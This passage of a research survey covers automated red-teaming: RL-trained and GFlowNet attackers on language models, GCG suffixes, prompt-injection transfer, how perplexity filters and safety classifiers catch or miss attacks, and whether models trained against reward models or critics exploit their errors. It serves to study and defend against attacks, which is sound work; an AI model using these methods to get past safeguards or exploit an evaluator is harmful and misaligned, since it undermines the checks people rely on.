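| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker's attacks became less varied sooner against the fixed defender, so a changing defender isn't necessary for this narrowing and may delay it. A delay would make sense, because an attack that stops working also stops earning rewards. But the timing could be partly chance, since there was only one run of each kind and the first two runs had already diverged after two updates, before their settings differed.

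The attacker trained at a lower learning rate kept more of its spread but succeeded less often. Much of its advantage in spread disappeared when Tava compared runs with similar success rates. When 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, this attacker kept 71% of its spread, compared with 87% for the co-trained attacker and 64% for the one facing a fixed defender.

Tava found signs that the narrowing starts with the reward, because the successful attacks it favors already resemble one another. At all 72 updates in the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks on the same goals. In the new runs, an attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded.

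One opening came to dominate the co-trained run with only a small advantage in success rate. Near the end of the run, more than 80% of attacks began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. This is close to the example of A and B, where a gap of 10 points and a KL weight of 0.005 mean that B is almost never used. The evidence that this small advantage was enough to make the opening dominant is still indirect, since Tava didn't change the reward or measure how each update altered the probability of particular attacks.

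A measure based on wording would not have shown the change. Two attacks on the same goal had very few three-word sequences in common throughout, and the distance based on that overlap stayed within 4% of its starting value. The attacks shared an opening and an approach but otherwise used different words.

### Rewards for randomness and novelty

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for choosing tokens less predictably. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied one to the first five tokens of each attack, which usually determine its tactic. The average distance between attacks on a goal rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker replaced its fictional authors with documentaries, training courses and consultants, but it still wrapped the request in a harmless scenario. A bonus 50% larger made its text incoherent. Another method,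 which balances the updates that raise and lower entropy, did not reduce the success rate but left the average distance at 0.30.

Hong and colleagues also reward novelty. Their attacker maximizes the average of

success − β × KL penalty + λ₁ × entropy + λ₂ × novelty

where novelty is higher when an attack differs from everything the attacker has written so far, in wording and in meaning. An attack therefore earns less each time the attacker repeats it. In the example above, B becomes the better choice as soon as A's novelty reward falls more than 0.1 below B's.

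The novelty reward greatly increased diversity without lowering success when GPT-2, a small early language model, was both attacker and target. On instruction-following tasks, it increased both diversity and success. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploring more helped the attacker find better attacks. They counted only successful attacks when measuring diversity, so random failures couldn't inflate the result.

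Kwon and colleagues got a much worse result from a novelty reward than Hong and colleagues did. It lowered PPO's success rate from 91.7% to 36.8% and raised the number of distinct successes only from three to four. The two studies used different models, but Hong and colleagues also counted every attack written during training, whereas Kwon and colleagues sampled from the finished attacker. A novelty reward can move an attacker from one narrow set of attacks to the next, so it covers many attacks over a whole run but produces little variety at any one time. When training an attacker this way, it is probably worth saving the attacks it writes during training.

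The novelty reward may also weaken as the history grows. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that the reward for new meanings stagnates as training continues. Its method compares new attacks with targets that change during training. It also requires a set level of success instead of maximizing success, so the attacker can seek novelty among attacks that succeed often enough. With a required success rate of 70%, A and B would both qualify, and the attacker could use them equally for an average of 85%.

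### Variety from the instructions

Another approach is to vary the attacker's goals. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first generate a varied set of goals, each with its own criteria for success, and then train the attacker on all of them. An attack succeeds only if it meets the criteria for the goal it was given, so the attacker can't rely on a single request. It could still use the same tactic for every goal, so it also gets a reward for differing from its own earlier attempts.

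Padmakumar and colleagues also vary the tactic in the instructions. For each goal, a large language model suggested 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise the request, and each training prompt combined one example with one disguise. The attacker often followed these suggestions. Training more than doubled its success rate on familiar goals, yet its successful attacks were only slightly more alike than those of the untrained model. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more diverse attacks. Training may therefore narrow the attacks much less when the instructions supply variety, although Padmakumar and colleagues didn't train a version without the suggestions for comparison.

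Another experiment added a reward for attacks that differed from a set written by the untrained model. In one run, this slightly lowered success on familiar goals, raised it on unfamiliar ones, and made the successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. But training collapsed with the settings that had worked best without the extra reward, and the attacker almost never succeeded. Each result comes from a single run. Both runs weighted the two rewards equally, and a smaller weight on the extra reward might have prevented the collapse.

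### Flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues first used one to attack language models in 2024. Training minimizes

[log Z + log π(y) − log R(y)]²

where π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes attack y, R(y) is the attack's reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. If this loss is zero for every attack, then π(y) = R(y) / Z, which gives the 53% and 47% in the example. An attacker that used only A would have a large loss on B, so unlike PPO, it has a reason to keep B.

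In practice, nobody can add up the rewards of all possible attacks, so the network has to learn an estimate of Z. Kwon and colleagues argue that errors in this estimate make training unstable and cause the network to narrow. Their Stable-GFlowNet compares two attacks at a time instead:

[log (π(y₁) / π(y₂)) − log (R(y₁) / R(y₂))]²

Z cancels out, and the optimum stays the same. The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference may be noise from the target or the judge.

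Stable-GFlowNet found 134 distinct successful attacks and the original flow network found 18, with success rates of 92.6% and 93.8%, so the extra variety barely lowered the success rate. But much of the gain came from a simpler change to the reward. The original method multiplies the reward by the probability that a reference model would write the text, which discourages gibberish but also favors attacks the reference model would write anyway. Kwon and colleagues instead give no reward to attacks whose least likely tokens are too improbable. In a separate test, this change alone raised the original network's count from 14 to 67. Comparing pairs raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. Replacing Z with an average over each batch worked about as well as comparing pairs, with a count of 106.

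Kwon and colleagues also tested diversity without grouping attacks by similarity. They trained the target to refuse one attacker's attacks, then tested the other attackers against it. After the target was trained on the original flow network's attacks, 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded, while only 0.03% of the original network's attacks succeeded after training on Stable-GFlowNet's. The two attackers had almost the same success rate before this training, so the difference probably reflects how many of the target's weaknesses each had found.

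In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) likewise found that success and diversity can rise together. They started with an attacker that had learned only to imitate existing attacks, then trained it as a flow network and had it imitate its own best attacks. Against Gemma 3 4B, its success rate rose from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The similarity score covers all attacks, including failed ones. The starting attacker may also have been unusually narrow because it learned from a fairly repetitive dataset.

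### Direct searches and restarts

Direct optimization can also aim for variety. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses language models with fixed weights to search for text. It keeps the best attack found for each combination in a grid of attack styles and topics. At each step, a language model rewrites a stored attack to fit another combination, and the new version replaces the attack already there if it works better. This approach, called quality-diversity search, won't drop a style because another works better, but it is limited to the styles in the grid.

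In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, Rainbow Teaming found 33 distinct successful attacks, more than PPO or the original flow network and about a quarter as many as Stable-GFlowNet, but its success rate was very low. A direct search can therefore produce more variety than some trained attackers, at least on a weak target.

Restarting PGD or GCG from different points is even simpler. The runs are independent, so a slightly better attack can't gradually displace the rest as it does in reinforcement learning. But every run could still end at the same weakness. Mądry and colleagues found nearly perpendicular solutions with PGD, but this doesn't rule out a shared weakness, because unrelated random perturbations with hundreds of pixel values would be nearly perpendicular too.

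GCG's distinct attacks are also hard to count. The thousands of working suffixes per request that Liao and Sun found must include many near-copies, because GCG replaces one token at a time. Separate searches should give more variety but take much longer. At Hu and colleagues' 20.6 minutes per search, 134 searches would take 46 hours, even if all of them succeeded. Stable-GFlowNet trained in under half an hour, though against a smaller target and with a free choice of topics. Diversity scores designed for ordinary sentences may also be unreliable for gibberish, because almost any two gibberish suffixes look different.

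Training the target on one attacker's output and testing it with another avoids that problem, and some of the image experiments described earlier did this. Jiang and colleagues' classifier, trained against a network that saw only the image, had almost no defense against PGD. Classifiers trained against Dong and colleagues' attack networks, which received gradients and a reward for variety, resisted PGD slightly better than a PGD-trained classifier did. On images, then, direct optimization covered far more weaknesses than a simple trained attacker but had little or no advantage over trained attackers built for diversity.

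## Why trained attacks look different and where they transfer

Direct optimization usually produces image perturbations that look like fine speckle and text suffixes that look like gibberish. Trained attackers more often produce smooth patterns and readable prose. The cause could be the structure of the attack network, what the attacker learned before attack training, or the need to serve many inputs at once. On images, the network's structure explains much of the difference. On text, the source of the candidate wording matters most. Readable attacks get past filters that flag unlikely text, but they don't necessarily transfer better to other models.

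### Smoothness from the network's structure

PGD computes a separate slope for every pixel value, so it can easily brighten one pixel and darken the next. A convolutional generator usually starts from a coarse grid and enlarges it in stages (upsampling), using small filters applied across the whole image. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) showed in *Watch your Up-Convolution* that common upsampling methods keep image generators from reproducing the mix of coarse (low-frequency) and fine (high-frequency) detail in natural images. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020) found in *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* that convolutional GANs have trouble learning high frequencies however common they are in the training data, so the scarcity of fine detail in photographs isn't the only reason for the problem.

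Schwarz, Liao and Geiger tested the upsampling methods separately in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021). They trained a generator, without a discriminator, to reproduce ten small images as exactly as possible. One set of images was artificial, with a coarse and a fine component of equal strength, and the other was faces. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher means a closer copy.

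| Upsampling method | Artificial images | Faces | Result on the artificial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear (blends neighboring pixels) | 21.1 | 34.9 | Fine component poor throughout |
| Nearest neighbor (copies pixels) | 30.7 | 40.9 | Coarse component first, fine one later |
| Zero insertion (puts blanks between pixels) | 38.6 | 42.4 | Both at about the same speed, with checkerboard patterns |
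| Reshaping (rearranges channels into pixels) | 38.6 | 42.3 | Both at about the same speed, with checkerboard patterns |

A difference of 20 decibels means a tenfold difference in typical pixel error, so the bilinear generator's errors on the artificial images were about 7.5 times as large as those of the last two. Adding a penalty for errors in the frequency spectrum removed the checkerboards but helped the bilinear generator less.

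Baluja and Fischer's attack networks follow the same pattern. Two of their three designs for redrawing photographs used deconvolution, a learned form of upsampling, and tended to produce checkerboards. The third used bilinear resizing and produced smooth images. All three also replaced much of the photograph's fine detail with detail that served the attack. Baluja and Fischer suggest this happened because the networks couldn't redraw edges exactly, so they already incurred a distortion penalty there and further changes added little to it. In a picture of a dog, many of the networks barely altered the sky but substantially changed the edges of the dog's face.

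### One network for one image

Each of those networks generated attacks for many images, so the attacks' smoothness could come from sharing a network across images as well as from the network's structure. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2017) separates these explanations by training a new network for every image. It showed that a generator with random starting weights can remove noise or fill in missing parts of an image without learning from any other images, so the generator's structure alone favors natural-looking results.

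This bias mostly affects the order in which the network learns. Chakrabarty and Maji (2019), in *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior*, found that the network fits low frequencies first, so stopping early has much the same effect as blurring. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) reports that a large enough network can also fit pure noise, but takes far more steps than it needs for a photograph. Training may therefore reach a smoother attack first and stop there, even if the attack network could in principle reproduce PGD's speckle.

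Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, turned the technique into an attack. For each photograph x, they trained a fresh network to turn a fixed map of random noise N into an image that resembles x but gets the wrong label. Training minimizes

error(G_w(N), wrong label) + λ × (squared distance between G_w(N) and x)

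where G_w(N) is the network's output and λ is 0.00001. The perturbations had less of the speckle that direct attacks produce, so sharing isn't necessary for a smoother result.

They also survived small changes to the image better than most direct attacks. The table shows how often the classifier VGG-19 was still wrong on 1,000 photographs after a rotation of up to half a degree or JPEG compression at 80% quality. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack are direct methods that look for very small perturbations.

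| Attack | No change | Rotation | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Image Prior | 100% | 45% | 63% |
| Iterative FGSM, small budget | 100% | 7% | 11% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 5% | 7% |
| DeepFool | 98% | 37% | 57% |
| Iterative FGSM, large budget | 100% | 76% | 99% |

Some of this advantage probably comes from larger perturbations. When Gittings and colleagues asked people which altered image was closer to the original, 78% of answers favored Carlini–Wagner over Deep Image Prior and 17% favored Deep Image Prior. DeepFool's perturbations were also less visible than Deep Image Prior's and survived almost as well, so an attacker doesn't need to train a network to get a fairly durable perturbation. A network that redraws the whole photograph also loses some of its fine detail, and that loss counts as part of the perturbation even where it doesn't help the attack.

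### Where readable text comes from

The bias of a language-model attacker comes mainly from pretraining. The usual measure of how natural a text looks to a model is its perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −log p over the tokens)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. GCG's loss includes no penalty for unlikely text, so GCG uses whatever tokens lower the loss. A language model samples from its own predictions and rarely proposes gibberish in the first place.

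*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* tracked perplexity through IHO's six training cycles, using the target's own probabilities. Before training, the prompts varied widely in perplexity, and some were extremely unlikely, such as strings of repeated line breaks. Many of the target's replies were incoherent, and these almost always got low harm scores. Incoherent replies had visibly decreased by the third cycle, and hardly any remained by the sixth.

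The clearest change was in the replies. Prompt perplexity predicted failure poorly except above 100, and some very unlikely prompts still worked as long as the reply was fluent. If IHO's prompts are readable, most of that readability probably comes from the model it started with.

Training did help at the beginning. IHO starts from a base model, which has no training for conversation, so some of its first prompts were empty or gibberish. In smaller tests with a single training cycle, IHO's developers found that the prompts rejected in training were often empty or gibberish, while the preferred ones were usually coherent. The first cycle therefore partly taught the attacker to write usable text, and the empty prompts disappeared.

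The KL penalty seems less important than the starting model. IHO tested penalty weights from 0.05 to 0.3. A low weight reduced the variety of tokens less than one might expect, but a high learning rate reduced it sharply at every weight. IHO trained only a small set of added parameters, which also limits how far the attacker can move from the starting model. Token variety doesn't measure fluency, but RL-Hammer's attacks didn't turn into gibberish even without a KL penalty.

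Pretraining can't guarantee readable attacks either. AmpleGCG began as Llama 2, which writes fluent English, and learned gibberish from GCG's suffixes.

### What sharing adds

A generator trained to attack many inputs should rely more on features that work widely than on the quirks of one input. The piece of soccer ball that Baluja and Fischer's largest network added to every photograph fits this idea. That network's last layer can set each pixel separately, so convolutional smoothing can't easily explain why the pattern was coherent. To work on many photographs, a single pattern probably has to exploit what the classifier generally associates with soccer balls. But Baluja and Fischer saw recognizable patterns like this in only one of their designs, so the evidence is limited.

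On text, sharing doesn't make attacks readable:

| Attack | What the search changes | Goals served | Source of candidate text | Typical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate searches | Text | One | Token replacements | Gibberish |
| GCG, shared search | Text | Many | Token replacements | Gibberish |
| TAP, single-task | Text | One | Language model | Fluent |
| AmpleGCG | Weights | Many | Model trained on GCG's suffixes | Gibberish |
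| IHO | Weights | Many | Pretrained language model | Mostly coherent |

Whether an attack is readable depends on where its candidate text comes from, not on whether the method trains weights or serves many goals. The difference isn't absolute, since Hofer and colleagues noticed that one of GCG's injections contained a garbled phrase about agreeing to send an email, which was the attacker's goal.

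### An odd suffix that worked on many tasks

AutoInject complicates this account. It trains a pretrained language model on one combination of user task and attacker goal at a time, with a KL penalty of weight 1, far higher than the weights described earlier. Chen and colleagues found that the model still kept producing variants of a strange suffix built around a repeated religious exclamation and a few unrelated words. They tried the five most common variants on all 949 combinations in AgentDojo. The most successful worked on 70 combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 53 with GPT-4o-mini and 46 with GPT-4.1 nano, but only five with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two with GPT-5 nano.

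These counts need to be compared with results from the same attack without the suffix. AutoInject adds each suffix to a fixed text written by people, but the paper describes that text in two ways. The main text describes it as a direct instruction, which alone succeeded on 0.5% of combinations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If so, the best odd suffix raised the rate to 7.4%. The appendix gives a longer message that alone succeeded on 23.6%. If it was the text used, the suffix made the attack worse. Even compared with the direct instruction, the suffix raised the success rate by less than one percentage point on GPT-4.1 nano and lowered it on GPT-5 nano.

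Each training run attacked only one combination, so if the suffix does help, it can't work on many tasks because it was shared across combinations during training. Selection may partly explain its range, since Chen and colleagues tested the versions that came up most often.

The simplest version of the pretraining explanation also fails, because the attacker kept writing nonsense even though it started out writing fluent text and had a strong KL penalty. The penalty compares the attacker with the starting model given the same instructions, and those instructions included example suffixes. Chen and colleagues say that the odd suffixes may have come from these examples. Two of the five versions end with words that introduce an example suffix, which look copied from the instructions. If the starting model was already likely to copy its examples, the KL penalty would have preserved that tendency.

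The remaining explanation is therefore that an attacker tends to write what its starting model would write in response to its instructions, whether that is fluent prose or nonsense. This could explain why the suffix kept appearing, but not why it worked. Chen and colleagues suggest that religious or formal language may be associated with compliance in the targets' training data, but they didn't test this. Word order also mattered, since rearranging mostly the same words lowered the count on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 70 to 55 and raised it on GPT-5 nano from two to six.

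### Detection by filters and classifiers

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds too unlikely, so it should stop GCG and miss fluent attacks. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this in a test of 17 attacks and eight defenses on 160 forbidden questions. The table shows average success rates for seven of the attacks. Prompt-Guard is a small classifier that detects malicious prompts, and Llama Guard 3 is a language model that classifies unsafe content.

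| Attack | No added defense | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | Llama Guard 3 | All eight defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 57% | 9% | 12% | 17% | 2% |
| COLD | 45% | 45% | 39% | 25% | 17% |
| PAIR | 64% | 64% | 56% | 33% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 65% | 59% | 38% | 19% |
| LAA | 87% | 87% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter (trained) | 34% | 34% | 29% | 12% | 4% |
| MasterKey (trained) | 56% | 56% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

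The filter stopped about five-sixths of GCG's successful attacks and none of the other methods'. COLD also optimizes directly using the target's gradients, but it produces more natural text, so directly optimized attacks aren't always easy to detect. Trained attackers can also be detected easily. Prompt-Guard recognized every prompt from MasterKey, which starts from well-known jailbreaks written by people. It also recognized every prompt from LAA, a random search that starts from a human-written prompt.

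AdvPrompter's result is weak evidence of how well strong trained attackers avoid detection. Chu and colleagues could run AdvPrompter and GCG on only five of their nine models. Asking those five models the forbidden questions directly succeeded about 40% of the time. AdvPrompter did worse than that, and some of its successes that survived the filter may have been on questions the models would have answered anyway. PAIR and TAP have an advantage in the table because their averages include the other four models. On the same five models without added defenses, TAP's average was about equal to GCG's and PAIR's was slightly lower.

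Fluent text also does less to hide an attack from classifiers that assess meaning. Llama Guard 3 roughly halved PAIR's success rate, and IHO succeeded less often when a detector checked prompts and replies.

### Transfer to other models

GCG's suffixes usually lose much of their strength on new models. Hofer and colleagues took prompt injections that GCG had optimized on Qwen3 4B and tried them on seven other models. They used 20 task combinations where GCG had already worked on Qwen3 4B, so transfer on arbitrary tasks would be lower.

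| Target | Single-task GCG | Universal GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the original target) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% each | Under 2% each |

The universal injections, which share one suffix across many tasks, were weaker on the original target but stronger on the three larger Qwen models and on Gemini. A shared suffix probably relies less on the details of any one prompt, and some of those details may also be specific to one model.

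Part of GCG's poor transfer comes from its loss rather than its unreadable text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that GCG forces the target to begin its reply in a way that may be unnatural for it, and penalizes harmless differences in wording and formatting. They put the desired opening into the prompt to guide the target's reply, and counted only the first few tokens of that opening in the loss. They then optimized attacks on Llama 3 8B and tested them on seven other models.

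| Version | Success on Llama 3 8B | Average on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| Only the first tokens counted | 25.8% | 14.1% |
| Desired opening in the prompt | 51.0% | 44.8% |
| Both changes | 85.2% | 50.3% |

Putting the opening in the prompt produced most of the improvement in transfer. The opening is a readable instruction that might work on other models without any optimized tokens, so the search may be only partly responsible for the transfer. Transfer to the best-defended models remained low even with both changes, at 13.5% on GPT-4 and 10.7% on Gemma 7B.

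Fluent attacks can be as specific to one model's weaknesses as unreadable ones. TAP often succeeded against Qwen3 4B on its first attempt with a fake system message telling the agent to drop its current task. Hofer and colleagues found that such messages largely failed on GPT-5, where the successful injections fitted in with the user's request.

Trained attackers don't consistently transfer well either. IHO transferred well mainly between targets of similar robustness, and Baluja and Fischer's image attackers had to be trained on several targets to do reasonably well on new ones. Chen and colleagues' test of RL-Hammer on eight varied cases also included AutoInject. Both had been trained against GPT-5 nano, and both were also tried on other models. AutoInject supplied fixed suffixes, each trained on a single combination, while RL-Hammer had trained on many tasks and wrote a new attack for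 each case. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoInject succeeded 48.3% of the time and RL-Hammer 25.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 55.8% and 0%.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if transfer depended mainly on training on many tasks. However, RL-Hammer was limited to 3,900 queries, far fewer than in Wen and colleagues' own experiments. The choice of tasks also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues kept the attacker's goal fixed and varied the user's task across 16 banking tasks, AutoInject's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 1.7%.

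## What this implies for models trained against a flawed evaluator

Developers often train a model to score well with a neural network evaluator. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. Some replies score well only because of the reward model's errors. If trained attackers are weaker than direct optimization, this kind of training might exploit those errors less than a search for the highest-scoring reply to each prompt would. An experiment on simulated robots supports this argument. In later experiments, however, exploitation seemed to depend more on how far the search moved from the evaluator's training data than on whether it changed the model's weights or its outputs.

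### The argument and its premises

Let x be a prompt and y a reply. The evaluator's score has two parts:

E(x, y) = V(x, y) + error(x, y)

where V is the true quality of the reply. With the evaluator as the target, direct optimization seeks the highest E for each prompt separately, and training seeks the highest average over many prompts. The argument then runs:

1. Training a model against a learned evaluator resembles training an attack generator, since both adjust one set of weights to raise another network's score on many inputs.
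2. Attack generators find weaker exploits than direct optimization does, because of the amortization gap.
3. The cause of that gap, one set of weights having to serve many inputs, is also present when a model trains on many prompts.
4. Therefore, training a model's weights exploits an evaluator's errors less than optimizing each output separately would.

A model trained against a flawed evaluator only partly resembles an attack generator. An attack generator is rewarded only when its target fails, but the model can also raise its score by giving better answers. Developers also often keep updating the evaluator, while the target of an attack usually stays fixed.

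A trained model may score lower than direct optimization because it exploits fewer of the evaluator's errors or because its answers are worse. Suppose the right answer differs from prompt to prompt, while a flattering opening raises the score on all of them. Using the same weights for every prompt then makes the right answers harder to learn, but not the flattery. To test whether the trained model exploits fewer errors, researchers have to measure the evaluator's error directly.

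Even a very accurate evaluator can have errors that a search can find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes a network that learned to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other. It made no mistakes on 10 million random points, yet its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along most axes, so misclassified points had to exist. The essay concludes that an evaluator can be right almost every time on natural inputs and still be unsafe as a guide for an enormous search.

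### The robot-control experiment

*Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest controlled test. In it, simulated robots, such as a hopper and a walker, learned to move. A policy network chose each robot's actions, and a critic network estimated how much total reward would follow from an action. The policy was trained to get high estimates from the critic, so the critic acted as a learned evaluator.

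Marino and colleagues compared two kinds of policy:

- **Direct:** λ ← f(s)
- **Iterative:** λ ← f(s, λ, gradient), repeated five times per time step

Here s is the robot's current state, and λ is the mean and spread of the distribution from which the policy draws its action. The direct policy outputs λ in one pass. The iterative policy is a learned update rule of the kind described earlier, and its gradient comes from an objective that includes the critic's estimate. Both policies used the same learning algorithm and network size, with two layers of 256 units.

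Exploited errors can build up in this kind of training because the critic learns partly from its own estimates. Leaving out a term that rewards varied actions, its training target is

reward now + 0.99 × estimated value of the next action

If the policy picks a next action that the critic overrates, the excess goes into the target, and the critic learns to overrate the earlier action as well. The usual protection is to train two critics and combine their estimates pessimistically:

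combined estimate = mean − β × standard deviation

With β = 1, the combined estimate is the lower of the two critics' estimates. If the critics estimate 10 and 14, the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the combined estimate is 10. With β = 2.5, it falls to 7. The penalty is largest where the critics disagree most, and they are probably least reliable there.

Marino and colleagues measured overestimation by comparing the critics' estimates for 100 random state-action pairs with the results of running the simulation onward from each. With β = 1, the iterative policy had higher overestimation than the direct policy and changed faster during training. A larger β reduced both problems.

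| | Direct policy | Iterative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the gradient while choosing an action | No | Yes |
| Overestimation with β = 1 | Lower | Higher |
| β used on the hopper | 1 | 1.5 |
| β used on all other tasks | 1 | 2.5 |

Raising β didn't help the direct policies. On the hopper, an iterative policy performed worse with β = 2.5 because too much pessimism made its value estimates too low.

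This result fits the argument, but it is a narrower test than it appears. The iterative policy is also a trained network that has learned how to search, so the experiment compares two amortized methods, one of which gets feedback from the evaluator as it acts. The measurement also used random actions instead of the ones the policies chose, so it shows how much each policy had distorted its critics during training, not how much a particular choice exploited them. Amos notes that one-pass policies can also over-optimize a critic early in training and that iterative refinement makes the problem worse, so the two methods differ only in degree.

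More overestimation didn't make the robots perform worse, either. With the stronger penalty, the iterative policies earned at least as much real reward as the direct ones on every task. A stronger optimizer exploits more errors but also finds more actions that really are good, and Marino and colleagues could limit the exploitation while still finding those actions.

### Later tests with a shared critic

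In that experiment, each policy influenced the critics that judged it. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training one critic on recorded data and using it for every method. Its policies turn random numbers into an action over several steps. The base policy only imitates the recorded behavior. Some methods then train a policy's weights to get higher scores from the critic, while others leave the weights unchanged and use the critic during the steps that produce each action.

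Zhou and colleagues' own method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), belongs to the second group. At each step of generating an action, it estimates the finished action, computes the critic's gradient at that estimate and adjusts the action to raise the critic's score. Across 20 simulated tasks, it did slightly better than the best of five methods that trained the weights. So the critic's errors don't necessarily hurt real performance when a method searches on each output.

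Another per-output search computed the critic's gradient at the unfinished, noisy action. Its actions got higher critic scores than QGF's but performed poorly. Both methods optimized each action separately against the same critic, so the distinction between direct optimization and training can't explain the difference in performance. A better explanation is that the critic was trained only on finished actions, so its gradients at noisy ones were unreliable.

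Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RetraQ*, show why such gradients can mislead even when a critic fits its data perfectly. Suppose an action has two components, u and v, and that v is zero in all the recorded data. Consider two critics:

Q₁ = u + 0.75v and Q₂ = u − 0.75v

They agree on every recorded action, but following one would raise v and following the other would lower it. The data can't show which is right. RetraQ therefore removes most of the gradient's component that points away from the data, takes a step, and then moves the action back toward the data. In controlled tests, this gave higher true reward than following the raw gradient. On a real robot inserting a plug, RetraQ raised the success rate from 55.0% to 76.7% without changing the policy's weights.

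In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, Kim, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested amortization more directly. They trained a small network to predict a critic's guidance, so the robot no longer needed the critic when acting. Across 40 simulated tasks, the network's success rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than QGF's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.54). The table shows their results with MolmoAct2, a larger robot model. Best-of-N draws several actions from the unmodified policy and uses the one with the highest critic score.

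| Task group | No critic | QGF | Network that predicts guidance | Weights trained against the critic | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 75.4% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 53.8% | 10.4% |
| Object | 83.0% | 84.6% | 83.8% | 59.6% | 1.0% |
| Spatial | 75.8% | 76.0% | 77.4% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 65.8% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 53.2% | 0.2% |

Best-of-N failed almost completely. Picking actions at random would have kept the original success rate, so the critic must have scored some of the worst actions highest. Kim and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization of a critic that is reliable only for actions covered by its limited training data. The collapse isn't inevitable, since best-of-N with a smaller robot model changed success by at most 1.4 points on the corresponding groups.

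In the last two columns, training the weights did less damage than choosing each output by its score, which seems to support the argument. But QGF also optimizes each output and did no damage. Kim and colleagues also attribute the losses from weight training to too little training for such a large model, not to exploitation.

The paper's strongest evidence that amortization helps comes from experiments that varied how strongly the critic influenced the action. In simulation, the predicting network improved success at every strength from 0.25 to 4, while QGF's gains fluctuated. On a real robot, with strengths carried over from simulation, the network raised the success rate over 75 episodes from 66.7% to 84.0%, while QGF raised it to 68.0%. Sharing one network across many actions may have smoothed out the critic's local errors. However, the network also learned how each adjustment would affect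 the remaining steps, and its training targets averaged over nearby actions, so amortization may not be the cause of the improvement.

### Frozen evaluators, searching models and fresh feedback

The same question comes up in debates about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One argument on alignment forums starts from generative adversarial networks, where the discriminator normally keeps learning from the generator's images, so no trick fools it for long. If developers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the images would supposedly drift into strange patterns that the discriminator happened to accept. The argument predicts that a policy would go wrong in the same way once its critic stopped receiving new labels. This prediction rests on an analogy, not an experiment. If the prediction is right, sharing weights across inputs isn't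 enough protection, because the generator is itself an amortized attacker.

Skeptics answer that diffusion models, which make images by removing noise, don't fail like this, however much computation people spend on training or running them. But diffusion models learn to imitate their training images, not to maximize a discriminator's score, so their good behavior is weak evidence about models that do maximize one.

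Others distinguish a model shaped by an evaluator from one that searches for whatever the evaluator rates highly. Training rewards change a model's weights, but the finished model need not pursue the reward or even represent it. It might have learned to check its arithmetic because checking earned rewards, and now do so without predicting how the answer will be scored. A second model might generate many possible answers, predict the score of each and give the one with the highest predicted score. The second model is searching for the evaluator's errors, whether or not its developers intended it to, while the first repeats only the exploits that training happened to reinforce. People who hold this view advise against building the second kind at all, because they doubt that any evaluator could withstand a search by a model of similar ability.

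The first model is at most a trained attacker, while the second contains a direct optimizer. The distinction supports the argument only for models of the first kind. Even those models can reliably exploit an evaluator if training has rewarded the same exploit many times.

A third debate is about how much harm exploitation would do. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that many alignment plans rely on helper models that the main model could exploit. It rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low to medium for imitation learning, where the main model has little incentive to exploit the helper.

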